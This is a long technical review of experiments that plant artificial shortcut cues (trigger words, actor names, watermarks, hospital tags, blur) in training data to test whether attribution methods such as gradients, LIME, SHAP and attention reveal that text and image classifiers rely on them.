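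On BERT, replacing the L2 norm with the mean lowers precision from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46. For single tokens in SST2, the mean ranks the cue first in 41 percent of reviews, and the cue's average rank is 12. Its average rank in the other reviews must be about (12 − 0.41) / 0.59, or nearly 20, in sentences that average 20 tokens before any insertion. The cue therefore tends to rank either at the top or near the bottom. The method gives it an extreme score, but often with the wrong sign, as if the cue had counted against the prediction it caused. A person who looked for extreme scores in both directions might still notice it. The L2 norm avoids this problem because it is never negative, but for the same reason it can't show which label a word supports.

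The precision of integrated gradients depends on the choice of baseline. For text, the baseline can be a vector of zeros, BERT's mask token or its padding token. For single-token shortcuts, these give precisions of 0.29, 0.71 and 0.79 on SST2, and 0.59, 0.99 and 0.28 on IMDB, so the padding token is the best baseline on one dataset and the worst on the other. Increasing the number of steps along the path from 100 to 1,000 makes little difference. With the zero baseline on BERT, 1,000 steps give the same precision as gradient times input, which needs only one step.

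LIME has a similar setting, the token that replaces each hidden word. For the token-in-context shortcut in SST2, LIME's precision is 0.88 with BERT's "unknown word" token and 0.62 with its masking token. Bastings and colleagues think this may be because the training data for the sentiment task contains unknown words but never the masking token. An engineer usually chooses such settings without known correct answers to check them against, so a published success rate applies to her work only if she happens to use the same settings.

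### The dispute over "dragon" and "lizard"

A disagreement about an earlier result also centres on settings. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) added a word to 30 percent of the training reviews in SST, "dragon" if the review was positive and "lizard" if it was negative. They trained BERT on the modified data and checked how often a method ranked the added word first. Gradients ranked it first in 12.1 percent of cases and integrated gradients in 13.5 percent.

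Bastings and colleagues attribute these low figures to Pezeshkpour and colleagues' choice to average the gradient over the embedding dimensions, which performs badly on BERT. However, the averaged gradient scores 0.41 to 0.43 in Bastings and colleagues' test of single tokens in SST2, more than three times the disputed 0.12. Averaging can explain the drop from 0.99 to about 0.4, but something else must explain the rest.

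The explanation is even weaker for integrated gradients. The standard formula gives one value per embedding dimension, and Bastings and colleagues add these values up. Taking the mean instead would divide every token's total by the same number, leaving the ranking unchanged. Averaging therefore cannot have hurt Pezeshkpour and colleagues' result unless they used a different formula. The baseline might have hurt it, given how much the baseline matters elsewhere, but Bastings and colleagues report no test of the averaged version.

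The design of the cue is another possible cause. The model needs the cue to classify Bastings and colleagues' added examples. But "Dragon" appeared only in reviews that were already positive, so a model that detected the sentiment could classify them without it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report no test of whether their model relied on the two words, although they ran one for a natural cue in the same study.

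They also propose methods that combine feature attribution with training-point ranking. The best of these surfaced the added word in 99 percent of cases, but this doesn't establish that the model used the word. The method takes the training reviews most and least similar to the test review, as the model represents them, and finds the words that best separate the two groups. Even a model that represented reviews purely by sentiment would place positive reviews in one group and negative reviews in the other. "Dragon" would then separate the groups well, because it occurs in about 30 percent of positive reviews and in no negative ones. The 99 percent is therefore evidence of a correlation that the researchers had put in the data. Without a test of whether the model relied on the added words, the 12 and 13 percent can't count as failures of the attribution methods.

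### Articles that decide the label

Zhou and colleagues planted a cue made of ordinary words. They took 12,000 beer reviews, assigned positive and negative labels at random, and changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Only the articles could then help predict the label. Their network, an LSTM with an attention mechanism, reached over 97 percent accuracy.

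An attention mechanism assigns each position in the text a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and uses them to combine the network's representations of the words into one summary. People often read the weights as a measure of importance. If that reading were right, nearly all the weight in this network should have gone to articles. Articles received 8.6 percent of it, close to their 7.9 percent share of the words. Over eleven training runs, they received an average of 10.3 percent.

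A likely reason is that the LSTM passes information along the sentence in both directions before attention is applied, so the representation at "beer" may already record that the word before it was "the". The network can then get the information needed for its answer from almost any position. The attention weights would accurately show which representations the network combined, but not which words determined its answer.

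A harder version of the test includes articles that look like the cue but carry no information. The researchers split each review in half, matched the articles in one half to the label, and chose those in the other half at random. When the useful articles were in the first half, the method seemed to succeed at first because the network's attention fell only on them, but this pattern did not persist when the researchers trained the network ten more times. Over all eleven runs, the useful articles received 15.9 percent of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 percent and the useless ones 12.6 percent.

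Those networks were all over 97 percent accurate, so nobody could have predicted from their accuracy that the explanations would vary so much. Gradients may be more stable than attention, but Bastings and colleagues did not test this by repeating their training.

Rationale models did far better on the same reviews. They have two parts, a selector that picks some of the words and a classifier that sees only those words. Zhou and colleagues tested two ways of training them and set the models to select between 7 and 15 percent of the words. Articles make up 7.9 percent of the words, so if a model selects 15 percent, only about half of its selection can be articles. The researchers therefore compared each model with the best result possible at its selection rate. Nearly all the models came close to that best result. One model, at the lowest rate, did not, and tended to pick the first few words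 of a review, which still included some articles.

When the useless articles were present, the rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles, but some models selected useless ones and left out useful ones. This was more common in the version trained by reinforcement learning, where the selector learns by trial and error. A reader of such a rationale would wrongly conclude that the articles in both halves mattered.

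Rationale models succeed partly because the classifier can't use a word that the selector withholds, so an accurate model must have selected at least some of the cue. Attention in an LSTM has no such restriction. The restriction also means that rationales explain only the model that produces them. An engineer who receives a finished classifier would have to train a new model to get rationales, and the new model might learn a different shortcut or none.

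### Cues that are not words

All these tests insert particular words. Bastings and colleagues chose such cues partly because the methods score individual tokens, and they doubt that a person could infer even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted words. In a later account, they say researchers should repeat the protocol for cues based on syntax or overlap.

A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another may answer yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. Pezeshkpour and colleagues give the example of "The banker is in a tall building" and "the banker is tall". Every word in the second sentence also appears in the first, so a faithful heat map might highlight all of them and still fail to reveal the shortcut. Precision@k for planted words can't measure this failure.

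*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) finds that large language models also frequently use shortcuts. It tests six kinds: word overlap, shared subsequences, shared grammatical constituents, negation, position and style. Of these, only negation can usually be traced to a particular word.

The models in the planted-word tests are also small by current standards. BERT has about 109 million parameters and Bastings and colleagues' LSTM about 5.5 million, and the researchers caution that models of a different size or depth may give different results. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) applied the test to GPT-2, a generative model from 2019, with actors' names as cues. They object that earlier studies, including that of Bastings and colleagues, planted only extreme shortcuts. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) puts trigger words into the worked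 examples in a large model's prompt, then masks each word and measures the change in performance. The trigger words stand out, and the paper presents the method as a promising way to detect shortcuts. But an engineer can read a prompt herself, whereas a shortcut from training data may come from millions of documents she has never seen.

Several recent studies of attribution in larger models use removal tests rather than planted answers. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) evaluates a new method on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 by altering parts of the input and measuring the effect. It reports that the new method beat the existing ones in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts such evidence only if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs, which addresses the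 old objection that these inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

Generative models pose a difficulty that classifiers don't, because they can often fill in missing text from what they learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes the sentences a method selected and checks how much of the original output the model can still produce. The output may hardly change even if the model did use those sentences. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested existing metrics for the faithfulness of explanations that language models write in words. They edited models to create pairs of explanations, one known to be faithful and the other unfaithful, and checked whether the metrics could distinguish them. All the metrics they tried often did no better than chance.

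## Tests with marks, patterns and blur in images

In images, researchers can plant cues that have no counterpart in text. A cue may be a printed mark or a change in brightness or focus that has no clear edge and is easy for a person to overlook. Experiments with both kinds show that explanation methods do much better with printed marks.

### Five alterations to photographs of birds

Zhou and colleagues wanted a task that would be hard without a cue. They trained a network on a standard collection of bird photographs, noted which pairs of species it confused most, and collected 1,200 new photographs of each of those species. They had in mind a model that seems to outperform people at telling a common tern from a Forster's tern but is later found to rely on an artefact of how the images were collected.

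Their five alterations imitate such artefacts:

- a blur outside a central circle, as when a photographer wants the subject to stand out
- a dimmed centre, as under different lighting
- shifted colours in a vertical stripe, as after a faulty conversion between file formats
- random pixels in a vertical stripe, as after data loss
- a watermark with letters and digits

The researchers trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species and one type of alteration. They assigned the labels at random and altered only the images labelled positive. About 70 percent of the networks exceeded 95 percent accuracy, and they tested five explanation methods on those networks. The methods were the gradient, LIME, a version of SHAP that uses gradients, SmoothGrad and GradCAM. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 copies of the image with added noise, and GradCAM builds a coarse map from the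 responses of the network's internal filters.

A faithful map of these networks would place nearly all its attribution in the altered region, but no method did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 percent of its attribution in the region where the region covered 40 percent of the image. On average, a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside it ((0.69 / 0.40) / (0.31 / 0.60) ≈ 3.3). But almost a third of the attribution fell on pixels that carry no information about the label. SHAP's success also depended strongly on the type of alteration, which an engineer looking for an unknown fault can't know in advance.

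This measure is stricter than a person looking at the map. Suppose a tag covers 5 percent of an X-ray, and each of its pixels gets ten times as much attribution as each pixel elsewhere. The tag's share of the attribution is then 50 / (50 + 95), or about 34 percent, although the engineer would spot the tag immediately. A low share therefore proves that much of the attribution is misplaced, but a person might still find the cue.

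A second comparison is less open to this objection, because the measure is strict at every stage of training and so shouldn't hide a trend. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must be relying more on the alteration, so the altered region's share should rise too. SHAP showed this rise most clearly for the watermark. For other methods and alterations, the trend was slight or erratic.

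Zhou and colleagues also trained 120 networks on labels that matched the original species to varying degrees. As the bird itself became more informative, SHAP's maps attributed less to the watermark, as they should, but the gradient's maps did so only on images that contained the watermark. SHAP's maps showed no such decrease for the other alterations, although SHAP is meant to approximate the Shapley value from which the researchers derived the expected range.

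### Absent cues and faint cues

The maps often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence led to a negative prediction. Zhou and colleagues think "negative" is the network's default answer.

LIME illustrates why this is hard to show in a map. Hiding a patch that contains a watermark changes the prediction, so LIME gives that patch a high score. In a photograph without a watermark, the evidence is an empty area, and hiding patches is unlikely to make a watermark appear there. The prediction stays negative in nearly every altered copy, so LIME has almost no variation to explain. Whatever it highlights may then look like the reason for the prediction. In the hospital example, the engineer could look through many maps of untagged healthy knees and never see a sign of the tag.

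To study faint cues, the researchers changed the strength of each alteration without changing its region. For example, they varied the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels and the proportion of random pixels in the noisy stripe from 2 to 10 percent. A faithful map should show any cue the network relies on, regardless of how visible the cue is to people. SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution than smaller ones, while the other results showed no consistent trend.

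SHAP, the best method in this experiment, does worst on the small watermarks that an engineer would overlook. This weakness matters more for debugging than its success on large watermarks, which she can notice by looking at a few images.

### Comparing defective models with normal ones

Zhou and colleagues measured how well a map covers a cue whose location they knew. Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether someone who had never seen the cue could tell from a map that the model relied on it, and whether a map would wrongly suggest that a normal model relied on a cue. They compared models whose spurious score showed that they relied on a cue with normal models, whose scores were low for every cue.

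Their models classified hand X-rays into five age groups, graded arthritis in knee X-rays, or identified ten dog breeds. The cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a striped pattern or a blurred background, and it always went with a single class. For the hand X-rays, this was the pre-puberty group. The researchers defined three measures and one variant:

- Known-signal detection compares the defective model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
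- Cause for concern compares the two models' maps of an image without the cue. If they are alike, someone who has only such images gets no warning.
- False alarm compares the two models' maps of an image with the cue. If they are alike, the map may suggest a shortcut that the normal model doesn't use.
- The variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's map with the ideal map for the defective one.

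For heat maps, they made these comparisons with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. They treated values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the hand X-rays. Each cell lists the values for the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network.

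| Measure | Tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 / 0.66 / 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.20 / 0.19 / 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 / 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.29 / 0.24 / 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 / 0.55 / 0.53 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 0.49 / 0.47 / 0.51 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 / 0.53 / 0.46 / 0.61 | not given |

All four methods highlight the tag reasonably well in models that rely on it, but they also highlight it in models that ignore it, with similarities to the ideal map of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the gradient's similarity is 0.71 for the defective models and 0.76 for the normal ones. A bright tag on a heat map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues supports this conclusion, since every method highlighted the mark whether or not it predicted the label.

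Guided backpropagation has the best detection score for the tag but also the worst false-alarm scores. Earlier research that Adebayo and colleagues cite found that methods of this type hardly respond to changes in a network's later layers. Its high detection score may therefore come more from the sharp edges of the printed letters than from the model's use of the tag.

For the blurred background, similarity to the ideal map is at most 0.21. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal this cue even to someone who knows about it. But the size of the failure is uncertain. The ideal map highlights the whole background, yet blurring a uniformly dark part of an X-ray changes almost nothing. A network can detect blur only where the image had detail to lose, so a faithful map that highlighted only those places would score badly. An appendix table in the same paper gives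 similarities to the ground truth of 0.49 to 0.92 for models trained on blurred hand X-rays. The table uses another name for the measure, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The cause-for-concern figures for the tag are also hard to interpret. Three of the four methods score between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. Taken literally, the defective model's maps differ considerably from the normal model's even when no tag is present. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these maps don't reveal the fault. They may well be right, because an engineer with only one model can't tell from its map that a normal model would have produced a different one. But the scores alone don't establish this, since two normal models trained from different starting points may also produce different maps, and the scale's reference point is random images,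 not pairs of normal models.

TCAV and training-point ranking depend even more on knowing what to look for. TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. It had difficulty with blur even when they tested for it. When they used only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, its scores for defective and normal models did not differ significantly. ACE, an automatic variant, cuts images into segments and uses these as concepts, so nobody has to name them in advance. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

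Training-point ranking responded to all three cues, including blur. For test images with the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also had it when the model was defective than when it was normal. But the share of top-ranked images from the test image's class, a standard quality check for such rankings, also rose. In the hand data, every tagged training image belongs to the pre-puberty class, so ranking tagged images highly makes the result look more consistent. An engineer who relied on this check would have more confidence in the defective model than in the normal one.

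### Differences that a classifier can find

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues underestimate how much information explanations contain. They replace the human user with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a defective or a normal model.

The researchers used two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cue was a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise across the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the other 30 of each. Its accuracy is called the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would score 0.5.

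With integrated gradients heat maps, the score on dSprites was 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise. On 3dshapes, it was 0.99 to 1.00 for all three. The classifier remained at least 98 percent accurate on 3dshapes images without the cue from classes unconnected with it. Cardozo and colleagues see nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

They also object to the similarity measures, which they tested on artificial explanations, some ideal and some pure noise. The noise maps scored 0.97 on known-signal detection, compared with 1.00 for the ideal maps. The Explainer Divergence Score was 0.51 for the noise maps and 0.82 for the ideal ones. Adebayo and colleagues, in contrast, report that two random images have an SSIM below 0.001.

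A difference in scaling may explain this disagreement. SSIM includes small constants that prevent division by zero. For two unrelated maps with the same average brightness and variances v₁ and v₂, it is roughly

SSIM ≈ C / (v₁ + v₂ + C)

where C is usually 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. If both variances are 0.05, the result is about 0.01. If both are 0.00001, because the maps are nearly flat on that scale, it is about 0.98. The same measure can thus call two unrelated maps completely different or almost identical, so its values are hard to compare between studies that scale their maps differently.

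This objection weakens the similarity figures, but the main results of the two papers are compatible. The classifier was trained on explanations of 140 models whose condition the researchers knew, and it was tested on the same cue. The engineer has only one model, and to build such a collection she would have to know which cue to plant. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that people often can't perceive the information their classifier uses. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' user study, in which participants who did not know about the cue did not conclusively reject defective models.

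It is also unclear what the classifier detects. Training on altered data may change a network in ways that have little to do with where the cue appears, and the classifier could be recognizing those changes. Cardozo and colleagues found that even concept-based explanations differed slightly on unrelated images, for no obvious reason. Training the classifier on models that rely on squares and stripes, then testing it on models that rely on noise, would be closer to the engineer's problem. Success would suggest that explanations contain general signs of a shortcut, which software could look for even if people can't see them.

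### Rules that involve several objects

In the experiments so far, one cue is enough to determine the prediction. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) introduced SMERF, a framework for studying what happens when a model combines several features. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and show up to three white objects at random positions on a black background: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box.

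The researchers label these images so that a network learns one of seven rules. Under a simple rule, the answer is "positive" whenever the large box is present. A more complex rule requires both boxes. Under another, the answer depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise. Since the researchers can generate any number of images that differ in a single object, they can check that the network follows the intended rule for every combination of objects. They count a method as successful on a type of image if more than half of its attribution falls on the objects that the rule uses for that type.

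With simple rules, most methods passed this threshold on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and a related method did not. Even for the successful methods, the relevant object's share fell when irrelevant objects appeared beside it. With complex rules, every method's average score dropped, and the best, including integrated gradients, barely reached one half. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so a person could not tell from its maps which rule the network was following. The researchers found similar declines with two larger network designs and with networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs.

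Some of the success with simple rules may come from the black background. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, so all the attribution falls on the objects. If only one object is visible, it gets all the attribution, whether or not the network should use it. The plain gradient doesn't have this advantage. This would explain why it does badly here and why the other methods lose accuracy as objects fill more of the image.

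The scores fell further when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. No method came near the threshold on its hardest type of image, even with a simple rule. The researchers infer that their framework's results are roughly an "optimistic upper bound" on performance in more complicated real settings. If so, a method that fails with boxes and letters is unlikely to work on X-rays, though the success rates would not carry over. The stadium experiment supports this for one change of background. Real datasets differ in more ways, and a network trained on one might rely on a single large feature that is easier to highlight than a combination of small ones.

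### Networks built by hand

Zhang and colleagues ran their tests on the colour-counting network they built by hand for *AttributionLab*. They reason that a method meant for a class of networks must also work on one they designed themselves. Their score, which ranges from 0 to 1, combines how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels with how much of the relevant area the map covers. A method passes if it scores at least 0.5.

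Whether a method passed often depended on its settings. Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline matched the background, a nearly black grey. The matching baseline gives the background a score of exactly zero. A photograph has no single background colour, so an engineer can't look up the right baseline. LIME's result depended on the program that divides the image into patches. It failed with one common program, passed at 0.5 but not at 0.6 with another, and passed at both levels with the recent segmentation model SAM. LIME has a particular problem with faint cues, because a segmentation program may not separate a barely detectable mark from its surroundings.

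DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often assigned opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of the same colour, so its maps could show where the evidence was but not whether it counted for or against the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues also used the hand-built network to check deletion and insertion tests, which remove or insert pixels and measure how the prediction changes. They built one version of the network that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that responds to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. They then compared each test's ranking of explanation methods with the ranking based on the known answer. The unpredictable responses to unfamiliar colours lowered the rank correlation from 0.42 to 0.02 for the insertion test and from 0.61 to 0.47 for the deletion test.

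These results give the strongest evidence about why a method fails, because the researchers can change one setting and know that the network's reasoning has stayed the same. They are much weaker evidence about how often it will fail in practice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and counting coloured pixels is a very different task from diagnosing arthritis.

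### Visible, local and single cues

The methods succeed most often when the cue is visible to people, stays in one small area and decides the prediction alone. The evidence is strongest for the last property. Kim and colleagues changed the number of objects in the rule while keeping the objects' appearance the same, and every method performed worse. In tests on text, Bastings and colleagues also found that many methods did worse when a second word was added to the cue.

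The effects of visibility and location are harder to separate. The hospital tag is both conspicuous and confined to one area, whereas the blurred background is neither, so Adebayo and colleagues' comparison can't show which difference matters. Zhou and colleagues varied strength within a fixed region but found a clear effect only for SHAP on the watermark. The failure on blur may therefore be due as much to its extent as to its faintness. In Cardozo and colleagues' experiment, noise covering the whole image lowered the classifier's accuracy on dSprites heat maps but hardly affected it on 3dshapes, so a widespread cue can still alter the maps in ways that software detects.

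This matters for X-rays because natural shortcuts aren't always printed tags. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can affect the whole film, so a faithful heat map might highlight the bone along with everything else.

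## Experiments that make the inserted cue weaker, rarer or more natural

Most of the cues described so far were extreme. Every added review with the single token "zeroa" was negative, and the alterations to bird photographs were often the only guide to the label. A network gets no information about who put a feature into its training data, so a planted tag and an accidental one should affect it in the same way if they are otherwise alike. But the two may differ in how many images carry them, how often they predict the right label, how easily a network learns them and how well they fit into the surrounding film. Researchers can change each of these properties and check whether a network still learns the cue, which most of their experiments measure, and whether explanation methods still find it, which few measure.

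### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs and colleagues built ActorCorr, a dataset with less extreme cues, in which the cue is an actor's name. Such a shortcut could easily arise naturally. If most reviews of one actor's films in a collection are negative, a model may learn to count the name against any film. The researchers used software to find people's names in IMDB film reviews and replaced the names with placeholders. They could then insert the name of another actor of the same gender, and the result still reads like an ordinary review. They also cut each review to two sentences.

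For each model, they arbitrarily chose two actors and inserted the "Good" actor's name into a few positive training reviews and the "Bad" actor's name into a few negative ones. The labels stay correct and the rest of each review still indicates the sentiment, so the model can use real evidence instead of the name, just as it could use the joint instead of a hospital tag in a medical image.

The researchers trained GPT-2 to label reviews as positive or negative. They tested it on about 10,000 reviews three times, with the original names, with the Good actor's name and with the Bad actor's name. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers from four models, each with a different pair of actors, when 0.3 percent of the training data contained a cue.

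| Test reviews | Original name | Good actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1 | 96.8 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 69.9 | 33.4 | 87.4 |

Inserting the actor who points to the wrong label lowers accuracy by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 points on negative ones, or 33 points on average. It takes very few examples to produce this effect. The training set has 24,862 reviews, and 0.3 percent of that is about 75. (The paper also prints "0.03% (i.e. 72 reviews)", but 72 reviews are 0.29 percent of the set, so the smaller figure must be a misprint. An appendix makes a similar slip, giving 24 reviews as "0.01" when they are 0.1 percent.)

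When the researchers raised the frequency to 1 percent, the models followed the name almost every time. At 0.1 percent, they still report a significant average effect, but the results vary much more from model to model. The next table shows how many accuracy points each model lost on negative reviews when the Good actor's name replaced the original.

| Good actor | Cue in 0.1% of training data | 0.3% | 1% |
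|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Freeman | 16 | 24 | 82 |
| Meryl Streep | 1 | 51 | 68 |
| Tom Hanks | 0 | 41 | 70 |
| Cate Blanchett | 15 | 30 | 73 |

At 0.1 percent, two of the models had learned to use the Good actor's name and two had hardly learned to use it. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so the difference may be due to the names or to chance in training. Chance probably plays some part, because Streep's name has almost no effect at 0.1 percent and the largest effect at 0.3 percent. The average suggests that models use the name, but an explanation method that gave it no importance in the Hanks model would be correct. Researchers could expect every model to pass the verification step when "zeroa" appeared in thousands of examples, but with a rare cue they have to verify each model separately.

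Eshuijs and colleagues also lowered the purity of the cue while keeping its frequency at 0.1 percent. At a purity of 80 percent, an actor with 25 reviews would have about 20 with the expected label and 5 with the other. Accuracy still fell by an average of 4 points when the name indicated the wrong label. An imperfect cue can therefore influence a model that has other evidence to use, although the average could again include some models that use the name and others that don't. The researchers did not test explanation methods on these models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a less pure cue is harder to find.

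### Tracing the name through the network

To find out how the name changes the prediction, the researchers ran GPT-2 twice on the same review, once with the Bad actor and once with a random name of the same length and gender. They copied the output of one internal component from the second run into the first and measured how much the scores for the two labels changed. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest effect. Attention heads copy information from some tokens to others, and these copied it from the actor's name to the end of the text, where the model gives its answer.

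The name also had to pass through the network's first layer, which probably adds what the model has learned about that actor. When the researchers transplanted only these parts of the process into a review with a random name, they reproduced much of the shortcut's effect. The Bad actor lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 points and raised it on negative ones by 16.6 points, and the transplanted parts reproduced 11.0 and 11.4 of those points, respectively.

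The researchers turned this finding into an explanation method called Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the heads whose output clearly favours one label and gives each token i the score

HTA(i) = Σₕ Aₕ(i) × Dₕ(i)

Here Aₕ(i) is the share of attention that head h gives to token i from the end of the text, and Dₕ(i) measures how strongly the information it would copy from that token favours one label over the other. Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to an actor's surname, and the information there favours "negative" by 2. The surname's score for this head is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A word such as "boring" may carry stronger information, say 3, but if it gets only 0.1 of the attention, it scores 0.3.

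Attention weights alone did badly in Zhou and colleagues' test with articles. HTA also considers what a head copies, but both methods have the weakness that the information stored at a token may have come from earlier in the sentence. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that if a model gathers the sentiment of a whole sentence at the full stop, HTA may present the full stop as the most important token.

### Telling a shortcut name from an ordinary one

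The researchers compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews, using each review once with the Bad actor and once with a random name. A useful method should score the Bad actor higher than the random names. The researchers measured this with AUROC and Cohen's d. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut name scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Cohen's d is the difference between the two average scores divided by their typical spread.

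HTA and LIME had similar AUROCs, both higher than that of integrated gradients, but HTA had a higher Cohen's d than LIME. The paper shows the values only in a graph, but a calculation can show why the two measures can disagree. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 3 gives an AUROC of 0.98 and a d of 6 gives 1.00, which looks like a small improvement. But if an engineer has to choose a cut-off without knowing the curves and sets it one standard deviation too high, she would miss 31 percent of the shortcut names when d is 3 and only 2 percent when it is 6.

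This design has a control that most tests on text lack. A method that gives high scores to every actor's name would fail, just as a heat map that highlights every hospital tag would fail Adebayo and colleagues' false-alarm test. But the design doesn't measure whether the name stands out from the other words in the review, which an engineer would need to know if she had not already thought of names. HTA also had an advantage, because the researchers designed it after studying how GPT-2 handled this cue. They say other kinds of shortcut need further research.

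Switching off the heads that HTA identifies provides some independent support for the method. It reduced the average accuracy loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than a point, so these heads do carry much of the shortcut.

Rare cues seem to be harder for the method to detect. When the cue was common, a few components produced most of its effect. When it was rare, more components contributed, and the most important head responded almost the same way to shortcut names and random names. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that particular components specialize in a shortcut only if it is common enough. If so, a method that relies on finding such components may miss a rare natural shortcut. However, they studied this with the Freeman models, and at a frequency of 0.03 percent Freeman's name did not reduce accuracy on negative reviews,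 so the models may not have learned a shortcut at the lowest frequencies.

They also tried HTA on reviews with no inserted shortcut. One ended with the rating "4/10", a well-known natural shortcut. HTA gave its highest score to "10", LIME to "vampire" and integrated gradients to "annoy". The researchers count this as a success for HTA, but they do not report removing the rating to see whether the prediction changed. The review also complains about actors who "annoy you to pieces", so the model may have classified it as negative based on legitimate evidence.

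### Learning from a handful of images

Shortcuts in image data can be even rarer. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, describe a face-recognition dataset in which one photograph of Tony Blair had a pink background. A network trained on this dataset became more likely to predict "Tony Blair" for any picture with a pink background.

They planted patterns in three standard image collections, each with at least 50,000 training images, and varied the number of marked training images from none to several thousand. Some patterns were small marks, such as a square in a corner, and others were a fixed layer of random noise over the whole image. For each network, they added the pattern to test images and measured the share of images for which the predicted probability of the target class rose by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern,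 this share was markedly higher with three marked training images than with none in all six combinations of collection and target class they examined.

This standard is much lower than the one Adebayo and colleagues used. If a network's estimate for the target class rises from 5 to 16 percent, the pattern has influenced it, but its answer may be the same as before. The effect on decisions appeared only with more marked training images. Networks trained without the pattern were already somewhat less accurate on marked test images, because the pattern made the images harder to classify. Accuracy on marked test images began to fall further at around 10 to 100 marked training images. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, so an engineer who checked only that would not notice the problem.

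The noise patterns generally had more influence than the small marks. Yang and colleagues conclude that networks may learn dispersed patterns more easily than concentrated ones. But noise over the whole image also changes more pixels, so the cause may be the total size of the change rather than its spread. Either explanation would be a problem for debugging, because heat maps do worst on cues that cover much of the image.

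The researchers explain this sensitivity with a mathematical model in which the key quantity is the strength of the cue relative to the random variation in the same part of the input. A simplified version that leaves out the ordinary features shows how it works. Suppose that a share γ of the training examples, all of them positive, contain a cue of strength a, and that the measurement also contains random noise with standard deviation σ. Positive and negative examples are equally common, with labels of +1 and −1. If we fit the best straight line to these data and write R for a²/σ², then adding the cue to a new example raises the prediction by

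Rγ / (1 + Rγ(1 − γ))

If one example in 1,000 contains the cue, the increase is 0.09 when R is 100, 0.91 when R is 10,000, and 1.00 when R is a million. When the cue is perfectly uniform and there is no noise, R has no upper limit, so the effect jumps from 0 to about 1 once a single example contains the cue. Ordinary features that help predict the label would reduce these numbers.

An inserted mark is almost always identical across images, which makes R large, while a natural cue usually varies. For example, hospital tags may be crooked or faded, and a scanner's contrast depends on the patient. Three identical marks may affect a network more than many variable ones, so frequency alone is a poor measure of how realistic an inserted cue is. Consistent with this explanation, Yang and colleagues found that adding random noise to the training images or penalizing large weights weakened the shortcut,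 though neither prevented it completely.

They also tested cues that were already in the photographs instead of drawing their own. The NICO++ collection contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as autumn, grass and water. For each trial, they removed every training image with a certain context and then put back a few that all showed the same object, for example aeroplanes in autumn. They then counted how often the network mistook other objects in autumn scenes for aeroplanes. In five of nine trials, ten training images were enough to cause a statistically significant increase in such mistakes.

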